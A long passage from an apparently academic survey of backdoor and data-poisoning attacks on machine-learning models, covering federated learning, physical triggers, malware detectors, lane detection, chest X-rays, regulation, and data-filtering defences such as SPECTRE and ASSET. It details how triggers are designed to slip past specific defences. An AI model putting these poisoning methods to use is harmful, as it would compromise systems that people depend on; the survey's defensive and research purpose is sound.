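- In a repeat of the scaled attack, four attackers with pieces kept 8.5 points more success after 100 further rounds than one attacker who struck once. Four attackers with the whole trigger kept 22.8 points more. One attacker who struck four times came within 6.1 points of them.

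The advantage that Xie and colleagues found therefore came mostly from poisoning four times instead of once. Splitting helped only in some layouts. Lian and colleagues got the best results by putting the four pieces in the corners of the image, although the 2020 paper reported that corners worked badly. In that earlier test, each attacker sent one scaled update, which may explain the difference.

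They also found that the model effectively learns several triggers from the four pieces, rather than one. In the typical model trained on pieces, the best single piece worked 86% as well as the whole trigger, compared with 19% in a model trained on the whole trigger. A defender who tests only the complete pattern could therefore declare a model clean while a single bar still activates the backdoor. They checked 15 papers that used the attack as a benchmark, and none had tested the pieces separately.

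### How many devices an attacker can control

All these experiments assume that the attacker controls a large share of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic for large systems. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would control 250 million phones. They estimate that an attacker who only poisons local data could reach at most about 0.1% of clients. An attacker who tampers with updates could reach at most about 0.01%, because tampering requires breaking into each phone. Buying the phones instead would cost about $25 each.

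Random selection makes such small shares weaker still. If 0.1% of clients are malicious and the server picks 50 for each round, the chance of at least one malicious client is

$$1-0.999^{50}\approx 4.9\%.$$

In about 19 of 20 rounds, only honest clients train the model, and they gradually overwrite what the attacker has added.

Their experiments support the objection only in part. They tested attacks that lower the model's overall accuracy, and found that poisoned data from 0.1% of clients reduced it on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 85.1%. A backdoor need not lower accuracy, so that result does not show whether one would form. The word-prediction experiment is more relevant. Data poisoning there needed 400 of the 80,000 participants, or 0.5%, which is five times the limit proposed for that attack. Model replacement needed 8, or 0.01%, which is just within its proposed limit. The objection is therefore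 much stronger against mislabelled data than against tampered updates. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, 2019) likewise found that, without defences, an attack's success depends largely on the share of malicious clients.

One response is to make each malicious client more effective. *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who controls a single client, which the server selects about five times in 50 rounds. The attacker simulates how different honest clients might train, searches for a trigger that works on all the simulated models, then trains on relabelled images that carry it. The backdoor worked 70–100% of the time in most tests, which covered 12 defences.

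A single client is still 1% of a group of 100, and would be a far smaller share of a billion phones. Poisoning also doesn't explain all the success of such optimised triggers. In tests by Dao and colleagues, a different optimised trigger fooled the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before the attacker had poisoned anything, by exploiting weaknesses in the clean model.

Home gateways are harder to judge than phones. The DÏoT attack needs an infected device in roughly a fifth of the participating homes, far above 0.1%. But the attacker does not need to break into the gateways, and each model covers only one type of device. Since devices of one type share software, one flaw can expose nearly all of them. Mirai infected more than 145,000 devices, according to the researchers' slides. If these had all been one type of device, each in a separate home, they would have reached a quarter of the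 homes in a network of 580,000. The infections were spread over many products, so this is an upper limit on what that outbreak could have done.

Small industrial networks can be more vulnerable than networks of phones. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Edge Learning for Digital Twin 6G-enabled IoTs* (2023) simulated intrusion detection with 3 to 20 honest clients and 3 to 15 malicious ones. Such a high share of malicious clients is implausible among phones, but a factory with ten sensors from one careless supplier could come close to it.

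### Defences in federated learning

Most defences replace the plain average with a rule that is less sensitive to unusual updates. Dao and colleagues compared many of them on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them malicious. Three kinds of attack give very different pictures:

| Rule at the server | Patch trigger, many rounds | Patch trigger, one scaled update per attacker | Optimised trigger, many rounds |
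|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean: drop the highest and lowest values of each parameter | 82.6% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Norm clipping: shrink any update above a fixed size | 48.9% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Krum: keep only the update closest to the others | 5.1% | 75.8% | 100% |
| Robust learning rate: reverse the step where clients disagree | 11.3% | 0.0% | 60.8% |

The trimmed mean and norm clipping work well against scaled updates, which are unusually large, but less well against a client that simply trains on some mislabelled images, because its update is of ordinary size. Krum, by contrast, may choose a scaled update when there are several, because they resemble one another. It also lowers accuracy even without an attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured 46.9% accuracy with Krum, against 86.6% with plain averaging. With the robust learning rate, the attack's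 success varied more than the figures show. The patch trigger reached 100% success at some point during the attack before falling back.

Many defences assume that honest clients form a majority in every round. *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning* (2024) showed that random client selection sometimes breaks this assumption, and that in most cases backdoors could then get past all the existing defences it tested. If 20% of a large population is malicious and the server picks ten clients at random, at least six will be malicious in about 0.6% of rounds, or about twice in 300 rounds. With 0.1% malicious clients, this would practically never happen, so this weakness too depends on how many devices the attacker controls.

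Newer papers still differ in their assumptions. *FAROS* (2026) still relies on an honest majority among the selected clients, and *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) allows up to 8 malicious clients out of 20. *SecureDyn-FL* (2026), a federated intrusion detector for IoT networks, tests its defence against tampered updates, which is a different attack from slipping malicious traffic past an honest gateway.

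*ProtegoFed* (2026) is closer to the DÏoT case, although it deals with language models. It assumes that the server and all the clients are honest but that some of their training data are poisoned, and it has the clients help remove the poisoned data. Home gateways could do something similar, since they have access to traffic that the server does not. Nguyen and colleagues had already suggested filtering at the gateway, along with a detector sensitive enough to pick up small amounts of attack traffic.

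Privacy measures complicate these defences. Secure aggregation encrypts updates so that the server learns only their sum. Lian and colleagues note that this leaves Krum and the trimmed mean with no individual updates to compare. Limiting the size of updates and adding noise protects privacy and sometimes weakens backdoors, but it failed as a defence in the DÏoT experiments. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) studies attacks on systems that add such noise, and criticises earlier research for mostly treating privacy noise and backdoor defences separately.

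### Triggers that a device records by itself

An attacker can put a trigger into a camera's or microphone's data without taking over the device. They can wear the trigger in front of the camera or play it near the microphone, but someone still has to mislabel the data.

**Objects on faces.** Chen and colleagues had tried real glasses as a trigger in 2017. Wenger and colleagues ran a more thorough test, using 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers and seven kinds of object, including sunglasses, stickers, a bandana, temporary tattoos and earrings. Unlike the sunglasses, the earrings worked poorly, because a face-recognition network relies mainly on the centre of the face. A trigger therefore has to cover part of the face, which makes it easier for a guard at the door to notice.

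The attack needed a large share of poisoned photographs, but four well-known defences (spectral signatures, activation clustering, Neural Cleanse and STRIP) did badly against it. Real sunglasses look different depending on the angle, the light and the wearer, unlike a digital stamp, which adds the same pattern to every image.

An object detector draws a box around each person or thing in a picture. In *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022), Ma and colleagues used an ordinary shop-bought T-shirt as a trigger and trained detectors to draw no box around anyone wearing it. The false annotations in this attack leave out people who are plainly visible. A missing box could be easier to excuse than a wrong name, because annotators sometimes overlook people in crowded scenes.

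The researchers filmed 19 videos with different distances, angles, lighting and movement. In most of them, the detector missed the wearer all or nearly all of the time, and its accuracy on other pictures did not fall. The attack was weaker when the victim started from a backdoored model and retrained it on clean data, succeeding 78% of the time on average against one detector. This version requires the attacker to supply the model, so only the first result directly concerns poisoned training data.

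Audio triggers can be inaudible. *Can You Hear It?* (Koffas et al., 2021) added ultrasonic tones to recordings of spoken commands and relabelled them. With less than 1% of the data poisoned, the attack reached a 100% success rate. It also worked when the experimenters played the tone near a phone running the backdoored model.

Such a trigger fails if the equipment cannot store it. A digital recording with $f_s$ samples per second can represent frequencies only up to

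$$f_{\max} = \frac{f_s}{2}.$$

People hear up to about 20,000 Hz, so recording a tone too high to hear requires more than 40,000 samples per second. Speech systems often use 16,000, which preserves nothing above 8,000 Hz. A developer who filters out higher frequencies before reducing the sampling rate removes the tone from the training data and later inputs. An audible trigger, such as a short beep or background music, would remain, but anyone who listened to the recordings could hear it.

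## From 2021: what a hidden trigger does to security classifiers

The harm a backdoor can do depends on what the model's output controls. Misclassifying a frog as an airplane harms nobody, but a malicious program that a virus scanner classifies as harmless can run on every computer the scanner protects, and a car that misreads lane markings can leave the road.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Clean accuracy estimates how a model will perform on inputs drawn at random from the same source as the test set, not on inputs chosen by an attacker.

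Suppose two malware detectors, one trained on clean data and the other on poisoned data, each classify 9,900 of 10,000 ordinary test files correctly. The developer measures 99% accuracy for both. If an attacker then sends the poisoned detector 100 malicious files containing the trigger, an attack success rate of 95% means the detector misses 95 of them.

Even if those 100 files had been part of the test, accuracy would have fallen only to 9,905/10,100, or 98.1%. If $q$ is the share of triggered malware among the inputs, overall accuracy is

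$$A = (1-q)\cdot \mathrm{CA} + q\cdot(1-\mathrm{ASR}).$$

In the developer's test $q$ is 0 and accuracy is 99%. For the attacker's own files $q$ is 1 and accuracy is 5%.

The same problem affects face-spoofing detectors, which decide whether a camera image shows a live face or a fake such as a photograph. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes the detector accept one particular fake, with hardly any loss of overall accuracy. The altered training images show live faces and are labelled as live, so the attack is clean-label.

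### Malware detectors that learn from submitted files

Antivirus companies train their detectors on tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs. Many of these come from threat-intelligence platforms, where anyone can submit a file. The platform runs each file through a pool of antivirus engines and uses their verdicts as the label. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, studied an attacker who poisons this supply:

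1. The attacker adds a trigger to harmless programs and submits them.
2. The antivirus engines correctly label the programs harmless.
3. A company trains its detector on them, and the detector learns to treat the trigger as a sign of harmless software.
4. The attacker adds the same trigger to malware.

The labels in the second step are right, so this is clean-label poisoning. The attacker has little choice, because outside engines assign the labels.

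An attacker who controlled the labels could submit malware with the trigger and have it labelled harmless. By the calculation in section 2, such a sample can shift the model about twenty times as much as a harmless program that the model already classifies correctly. The attacker would probably need fewer samples and could choose the trigger less carefully. Severi and colleagues did not test this attack, so their results do not show how much easier it would be.

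An attacker can more plausibly control the labels when a developer takes a finished data set from someone else. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) discusses dirty-label attacks on systems that detect network intrusions. The attacker might upload a poisoned data set to a hosting site such as Kaggle, imitate the website of a genuine data set, or bribe an annotation company. According to the paper, researchers consider backdoors hard to plant in intrusion detectors.

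The detectors in the main experiments classify a program using a list of its features, such as file size, and the trigger is a particular combination of feature values. To choose it, Severi and colleagues used SHAP, a method that estimates how far each feature moved a model's score towards "malicious" or "harmless". They could then make a strong trigger by giving influential features unusual values, or an inconspicuous one by using values that are common in harmless programs.

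The researchers tested the attack on Windows programs from EMBER, a public collection with 600,000 labelled training samples, as well as on 10,000 PDF files and about 129,000 Android apps. The success rates below count only malware that the detector recognised before the attack. The Windows results are for LightGBM, a model that combines many decision trees.

| Files | Trigger | Poisoning rate | Triggered malware classified as harmless |
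|---|---|---|---|
| Windows programs | 8 features of any kind | 1% | over 97% |
| Windows programs | Only features that a tool can change in a real file | 1% | 55% |
| Windows programs | The same features, with values common in harmless programs | 1% | 17% |
| PDF files | 30 features | 1.5% | 79% |
| Android apps | 30 features | 2% | 57% |

The first row is for an attacker who can set any feature. In a real program, many features depend on one another or result from calculations that an attacker cannot easily reverse. Severi and colleagues excluded those, which left only 17 of EMBER's 2,351 features. The drop from 97% to 55% is therefore a better guide to the practical threat, and 55% is still a serious failure for a detector. In the experiment with freely chosen features, accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

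The attacker in the second row could only query the model. An attacker did much worse when they had to build the trigger with a different model and a fifth of the training data, and also wanted it to be inconspicuous. This attack reduced accuracy on triggered malware by about 11% at a poisoning rate of 1% and by about 40% at 4%.

Inconspicuous triggers are weaker but much harder to filter out. Severi and colleagues tried an isolation forest, an algorithm that flags samples unlike the rest, on the 32 most important features. It removed all 6,000 poisoned programs when the trigger had unusual values, but only 204 of them when the values were common in harmless software. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) studies this trade-off separately from the choice of features.

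### Malware attacks from 2022 to 2026

A backdoor that protects all malware also helps the attacker's competitors, and it leaves more for a defender to find. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *Jigsaw Puzzle* that MNTD, a detection method, could usually distinguish models with the EMBER backdoor from clean ones. MNTD trains thousands of small models, some with backdoors and some without, then trains another model to tell them apart.

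Yang and colleagues therefore designed a partial backdoor for Android malware. Their algorithm searches for a trigger that works only in combination with features common to one malware family. The poisoned samples are again harmless apps with correct labels. They made up 0.1% of the training set, or about 100 apps.

In tests on ten malware families, the detector classified 74–98% of the protected family's triggered apps as harmless. The trigger also worked on 9–66% of other malware, so for some families the backdoor was only loosely limited to the protected family. MNTD, STRIP, Neural Cleanse and activation clustering still did not reliably detect it. These results assume a well-informed attacker. When the attacker had access to only a tenth of the training data, the success rate for one of three families fell from 95% to 49%.

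In *RAMP*, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked malware detectors that read a program's raw bytes and are regularly updated with new files. Their attacker changes harmless programs until the current detector scores them as probable malware, then adds the trigger. The programs still do nothing harmful, so outside engines should label them harmless. During the update, the mismatch between features and label makes the detector rely on the trigger. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry distorted images for the same purpose in 2019.

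With 320 poisoned programs (1% of the training set), the attack's average success rate on a detector called MalConv rose from 5% with the trigger alone to 65% or 73%, depending on where the attacker put the extra bytes. Individual runs varied widely, and some exceeded 90%. On a newer version of MalConv, the average rose only from 10% to 14%. The choice of detector, which a data supplier does not make, therefore mattered more than the refinement of the attack.

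Xin and colleagues also checked the assumption about labels by submitting 100 altered programs of each kind to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus engines. Five or more engines flagged only 1% of them, although MalConv gave the programs an average malware score of 0.85.

### Lane detection

In 2017, BadNets used a backdoor to make a model misread stop signs as speed limit signs. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on the models that cars use to find their lanes. It assumes that a carmaker buys annotations from an outside company, which is common in the industry. The annotator marks the lane boundaries in each photograph, so a malicious data vendor or annotation company can supply both the trigger and the false label.

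The trigger was a pair of traffic cones in an unusual arrangement. In the dirty-label version of the attack, the experimenters inserted the cones into 20 to 100 of 3,626 training photographs and redrew a lane boundary so it led into the next lane. They then trained four different networks on the data.

A lane detector outputs points along a line instead of a class, so the usual attack success rate does not fit well. Han and colleagues measured the angle between the correct direction of travel and the predicted one:

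$$\alpha = \arccos\frac{\overrightarrow{P_sP_g}\cdot\overrightarrow{P_sP_t}}{\|\overrightarrow{P_sP_g}\|\,\|\overrightarrow{P_sP_t}\|}.$$

Here $P_s$ is the car's position, $P_g$ the correct destination in the picture and $P_t$ the destination the network predicts. The table gives the average angle for 50 test photographs with the cones.

| Network | No poisoned images | 20 poisoned images (0.6%) | 100 poisoned images (2.8%) |
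|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2° | 22.3° | 24.6° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 24.6° | 25.4° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 15.8° | 20.8° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 23.4° | 24.6° |

On photographs without the cones, the average error of the poisoned networks stayed below 3°. An error of 23° shifts a point 10 metres ahead about 3.9 metres to the side, roughly the width of a lane, so one triggered mistake could send a car into oncoming traffic.

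Han and colleagues accept that a person could spot the false annotations, and that this version works only if nobody inspects the data. Inspecting a data set this small would be easy. Someone who checked 300 photographs at random would have about an 80% chance of seeing at least one of 20 poisoned ones.

They also tested a version that uses the image-scaling camouflage from section 5 to hide a different road and the cones inside a correctly annotated photograph. In a road test of this version, a small unmanned vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn and drove into trees. The crash shows that a backdoored lane detector can be dangerous, but it does not show how often the attack would succeed on real roads.

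Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, found that existing lane-detection backdoors worked poorly on moving vehicles as the viewpoint, weather and lighting changed. Their own trigger, which can be mud spots on the road or the lens, raised the success rate by 25% on average over earlier methods.

### Chest X-rays

Hospitals and public archives supply most medical images for research. Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues used a US collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients in *Explainability Matters* (2021). Software extracted the labels, which cover 14 diseases, from radiologists' reports. The simulated attacker can change both images and labels before training. This attacker might be an insider who wants higher insurance payments or who works for a company seeking approval for a drug.

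The experimenters put a few black pixels on 40% of the training images. They labelled each of these images with one chosen disease and removed every other diagnosis. A triggered mistake could therefore lead to unnecessary treatment and hide a real illness.

With a trigger of 3 × 3 pixels, the network predicted the chosen disease with at least 90% confidence in 99.8% of cases. A network trained on unpoisoned data also did so in 27% of cases, and in 57% when the required confidence was 60%. These figures come from the training stage at which each network scored highest, so they exaggerate what a typical network would do.

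To measure ordinary performance, Nwadike and colleagues used the AUROC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a disease that is present than to one that is absent. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. On clean X-rays, the highest score was 0.85 with or without the backdoor. They also mixed triggered X-rays into the test set and scored the network against the true diagnoses:

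| Share of triggered X-rays in the test | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.852 |
| 1% | 0.847 |
| 10% | 0.761 |
| 50% | 0.662 |

An attacker who used the trigger on one patient in a hundred would leave the average almost unchanged.

The weak point of this study is its 40% poisoning rate. At least 40% of the images would carry the same diagnosis, and a curator who counted diagnoses would almost certainly notice. Attacks on other medical data need far less poisoning. *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* reports 98% success with 0.4% poisoning on a simple model that predicts deaths from electronic health records. Its trigger, a pattern of missing entries, is easier to learn than a mark on a photograph, so the result does not carry over to X-rays.

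### Other checks, retraining and easier attacks

A malware classifier is rarely the only safeguard. Companies can also run a suspicious program in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can do no damage, and watch what it does. A trigger that fools a classifier does not change how the program behaves. When Severi and colleagues ran triggered malware in a sandbox, 61–66% of the programs they had successfully altered were still recognisably malicious. The rest no longer worked as malware, which is a further drawback for the attacker.

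The protection depends on how many files reach the sandbox. Severi and colleagues say the classifier is often the first line of defence, used because it is fast. Suppose a company sandboxes a tenth of the files the classifier passes, and the sandbox catches 90% of the malware among them. Of the 95 files missed in the earlier example, the sandbox would catch about 9. If the company sandboxed every file, it would catch about 86, but the classifier would then save little work.

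For X-rays, the extra check is a radiologist. Nwadike and colleagues produced heat maps of the regions that influenced the network's answer. In their example, the highlighted area moved from the lungs to the black pixels in the middle of the image, which might make a doctor suspicious. They did not test a trigger placed where a real sign of disease could be. A car can compare its camera with other sensors, such as lidar, which measures distances with laser light. These sensors also rely on trained models, and *LidarFooler* describes a dirty-label attack on a lidar classifier. But an attacker would have to poison both the camera and lidar data sets and make the two models' errors agree.

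Retraining on clean data can weaken a backdoor, but sometimes only slightly. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) found that further training on a small amount of trusted data greatly reduced the effect of backdoors across a range of image models. But when Xin and colleagues removed the least active 30% of channels in one layer of MalConv and retrained the model on clean files, the attack's success rate fell only from 95% to 89%. *Neural Cleanse* also found that retraining on clean images alone left most of a backdoor in place.

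Malware-detection companies also retrain on new submissions, which gives the attacker another chance to add poison. Diluting the old poison would take a lot of clean data. Severi and colleagues' strongest attack still made the detector miss more than half of triggered malware at a poisoning rate of 0.25%. A company with 6,000 poisoned files among 600,000 would have to quadruple its training set with clean files to reach that rate. This estimate assumes that the attack's success depends on the share of poisoned files, not their number.

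The objection that attackers have easier options than poisoning is strongest for malware. In an evasion attack, the attacker modifies a malicious file until an existing detector misses it, without touching the training data. An attacker who only wants to get one file past one detector therefore has little reason to poison that data. Severi and colleagues cite successful evasion of both open-source and commercial detectors, but argue that a backdoor, which takes more effort at first, then works for many different malware samples. Xin and colleagues describe an evasion method, MalPatch, whose patches also work on many samples, which reduces the backdoor's advantage.

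Backdoors are more useful to attackers on the road. Han and colleagues argue that the patterns used to fool an unpoisoned lane detector look strange and may work on one road but not another, whereas the traffic cones that trigger a backdoor attract no attention. In medicine, someone who can edit both X-rays and diagnoses may find it simpler to falsify a record directly, so a backdoor would be useful mainly to someone who loses that access once the model is in use.

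### What rules and guidance ask of data buyers

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. It names data poisoning and requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to it. The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, not the contractor who sold the data. A high accuracy score alone would not satisfy the article, because cybersecurity is a separate requirement.

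No company has to comply yet. The original date for many systems was 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed it. The law was in force by late July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, explains that the new dates apply to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 15. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives both dates:

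| High-risk system | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, such as some biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Article 15 applies differently to the cases in this section. X-ray software that counts as a high-risk medical device falls under the later date. The EU regulates cars mostly through separate vehicle-approval rules, so Article 15 does not directly bind the maker of a lane detector. Under the Act's preamble, components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components of critical infrastructure, so an ordinary malware detector is probably not a high-risk system.

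NIST's 2025 taxonomy gives buyers and suppliers common terms for attacks, though it creates no legal duties. It treats control over labels as a separate capability from control over training data. A buyer can use that distinction to ask whether each contractor can alter the inputs and whether it can also decide the labels.

More practical advice came in May 2025 from US agencies and their partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA, CISA and FBI's *AI Data Security* (2025) is also voluntary. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. For data from third parties, the main recommendations are to:

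- check the data for malicious or inaccurate material before accepting it;
- record where each item came from and every later change, in a signed log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed;
- use hashes and digital signatures to detect tampering;
- consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data contain no known compromised material;
- look for anomalies and clean the data before every round of training.

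Hashes and signatures don't protect against a contractor who adds false labels before signing the data, though the log would help a buyer trace the poisoned data to its source later. A supplier's certificate is also limited, because it covers only compromised data that the supplier knows about. To guard against a dishonest contractor, the buyer has to check the data itself.

Some of the agencies' other advice works poorly against backdoors. They suggest watching for abrupt changes in a model's performance to distinguish an attack from gradual changes in the data, but a backdoor need not cause abrupt changes. They also recommend combining several different models, because poison may affect only some of them. In the lane-detection experiments, the same 20 photographs planted a backdoor in all four networks, so the models would need different training data as well.

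## From 2021: removing poisoned samples before training

Removing poisoned samples has an advantage over repairing a backdoored model, because the curator cleans the data once and developers can then train any model on it. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, tested this on 1.3 million photographs, 1% of them poisoned. They used a small network, ResNet-18, to find the poisoned photographs, then trained a vision transformer more than ten times as large on the rest. The three backdoors they planted worked 94–100% of the time in a network trained on the uncleaned data, and never in the transformer.

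A filter can miss poisoned samples or remove clean ones. Suppose 500 of 50,000 images are poisoned, and a filter removes 95% of the poisoned images and 5% of the clean ones. It deletes 475 poisoned images and 2,475 clean ones. Losing the clean images usually does little harm, but the 25 poisoned images that remain might. In *ASSET*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that little more than 30 leftover poisoned images on CIFAR-10 could still give an attack success rate above 30%, so the number that remain matters more than the percentage removed.

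### SPECTRE: estimating normal variation from suspect data

Spectral signatures can mistake normal variation for poison, and SCAn needs clean data to tell the two apart. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, showed how to estimate normal variation from the poisoned data themselves:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record the latent representation $h_i$ of every sample in a class. Keep only the $k$ directions in which the representations vary most, because 5,000 samples are too few to estimate how 4,096 numbers vary together.
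2. Estimate the average $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ of the clean samples with robust statistics, which limit the influence of a small group of unusual samples.
3. Rescale the representations to $\tilde h_i=\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h_i-\hat\mu)$. The clean samples now have a variance of about 1 in every direction, so a direction with a larger variance is suspicious.
4. Give each sample an outlier score and remove the highest-scoring ones, 1.5 times as many as the attacker is thought to have added.

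The score is

$$\tau_i=\frac{\tilde h_i^{\top}Q_\alpha\,\tilde h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q_\alpha)},\qquad Q_\alpha=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2-1}\right),$$

where $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the rescaled samples, $\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2$ is the largest variance in any direction, and $\alpha$ is 4. If the largest variance is 3, that direction gets a weight of $e^4\approx 55$. A direction with variance 2 gets $e^2\approx 7$ and one with variance 1 gets 1. The score therefore covers several suspicious directions at once. In one test with 500 poisoned images, scoring by the largest direction alone left 118 of them in the data, while the weighted score left none.

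Hayase and colleagues put a one-pixel trigger on pictures of trucks, labelled them "deer" and added them to CIFAR-10. The table gives the attack success rate after cleaning and retraining:

| Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |

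With 125 poisoned images, the two older filters made the attack stronger. They removed clean deer images and left most of the poisoned ones, which then made up a larger share of the class. Much of SPECTRE's advantage comes from its robust covariance estimate. SPECTRE found 124 of the 125 images when it used this estimate to rescale the data, compared with 51 when it used an ordinary covariance and none without rescaling. It also removed every poisoned image in nine tests of the clean-label attack by Turner, Tsipras and Mądry.

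In SPECTRE, Hayase and colleagues assume that the curator has no clean samples, although Luo and colleagues describe the method as relying on them. The curator must estimate how much of the class is poisoned, which is hard to know in advance.

### Attacks that blur the gap

SPECTRE still needs poisoned and clean samples to have different representations. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker who only supplies data can prevent this difference. Their Adaptive-Blend attack mixes a faint pattern into 300 CIFAR-10 images from all classes. A random half get the target label, and the rest keep their correct labels.

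The correctly labelled images resemble cover samples, but they come from the same classes as the mislabelled ones. The network can't fit both sets with a simple rule such as "pattern means airplane" or "pattern on a truck means airplane". It has to combine the pattern with details of each picture, so its representation of a poisoned truck image keeps more of the truck's features.

This also weakens the backdoor, so the attacker uses a stronger trigger at test time. Each training image contains a random half of the pattern's 16 pieces at an opacity of 0.15, and the test-time trigger is the whole pattern at 0.2. A second version, Adaptive-Patch, puts one of four see-through patches on each training image and uses two solid ones at test time.

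SPECTRE removed 96–100% of the poison from six older attacks, but only 6.9% from Adaptive-Blend and none from Adaptive-Patch. After retraining, these two attacks still succeeded 69.0% and 94.8% of the time, respectively. Both parts of the design were necessary. When Adaptive-Blend left out the correctly labelled images, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of its poison. When the full trigger was used in both training and attack, the success rate before any cleaning was only 52.1%, compared with 76.5% for the complete method. The attacker must keep the amount of poison small, because 1,000 mislabelled images were much easier to find than 150.

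The curator can choose the network used for cleaning, and the choice affects how much poison the defence removes. These tests used a ResNet-20 with 270,000 parameters. Qi and colleagues found that, with a ResNet-18 of 11.2 million parameters, SPECTRE removed 90.2% of the Adaptive-Blend poison and 77.8% of the Adaptive-Patch poison from CIFAR-10. But it removed none of either from a dataset of German traffic signs, so a larger network doesn't reliably solve the problem.

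### Beatrix: how features occur together

Beatrix, introduced in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022), uses a different signal. Earlier filters mostly compare the average representations of two groups, whereas Beatrix compares how features occur together. It computes a Gram matrix for each sample,

$$G_{ij}=\sum_k v_{ik}\,v_{jk},$$

where $v_{ik}$ is the strength of feature $i$ at position $k$ in the image. Suppose that two features of clean samples are either both present or both absent, equally often, while every poisoned sample has exactly one of them, again with equal frequency. Each feature has an average of 0.5 in both groups, but the average product is 0.5 for the clean samples and 0 for the poisoned ones.

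The curator needs some clean samples to learn which combinations are normal. In tests by Pan and colleagues on seven attacks, Beatrix removed 70.4% of the poison on average and 12.0% at worst, compared with an average of 68.2% for SPECTRE.

### Confusion training: making clean samples hard to learn

SPECTRE and Beatrix let the network learn in the usual way and then look for differences. Qi and colleagues argued that the curator should use control over training to create the difference. In confusion training, the curator continues training the backdoored network on the suspect data together with clean images that have random wrong labels. The loss is

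$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{\ell\big(f(\tilde X),\tilde Y\big)+(\lambda-1)\,\ell\big(f(X'),Y^*\big)}{\lambda},$$

where $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$ are suspect images and their labels, $X'$ are clean images and $Y^*$ their wrong labels, which change at every step. If $\lambda$ is 20, the clean images count for 95% of the loss.

The wrong labels make the network unlearn what a frog or a truck looks like, but they don't affect the link between the trigger and the target label, because none of the clean images contains the trigger. The curator repeats the training for several rounds, each time leaving out the samples that had the highest loss in the previous round, so the poison makes up a growing share of the data and becomes easier to detect. The curator then removes the suspect samples that the network still classifies according to their supplied labels.

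The main tests used 2,000 clean images. Pan and colleagues say that these images need correct labels, but Qi and colleagues used the backdoored network's own predictions as labels, since it is accurate on ordinary images. With only 250 clean images, the method still removed at least 84% of the poisoned samples from CIFAR-10, but it also removed up to 21% of the clean training images.

With the full 2,000, confusion training removed 94–100% of the poison in tests of eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on traffic signs. It removed at most 3.5% of the clean images, and no attack succeeded more than 3.7% of the time after retraining. The attacks included both adaptive ones and Tang and colleagues' partial backdoor. The method also found over 99% of the poison from Severi and colleagues' clean-label attack on the EMBER malware data.

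It worked less well when the backdoor depended on every class. In an all-to-all attack, it removed 86.6% of the poison, though the attack's success rate still fell to 5.7%. Results also varied widely when the curator used VGG16 or DenseNet121 networks, which are harder to train.

### ASSET: pushing the loss in opposite directions

ASSET also changes the training, but it can work without any labels. Pan and colleagues use 1,000 clean samples and a loss that measures how much a network's scores $z_1,\dots,z_k$ differ from their average $\bar z$:

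$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(z_i-\bar z)^2.$$

Scores of 2, 2 and 2 give a loss of 0, while scores of 6, 0 and 0 give 8. The curator alternates between lowering this loss on the trusted clean samples and raising it on the suspect data. Clean images in the suspect data resemble the trusted samples, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them. Poisoned images are affected mainly by the step that raises the loss, so they end up with a high loss. If the suspect data have labels, that step uses the ordinary classification loss, which gives good results sooner.

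When few images are poisoned, the step that raises the loss acts mostly on clean ones. A small second network therefore picks out the most suspicious samples in each batch, and the curator applies the step only to those.

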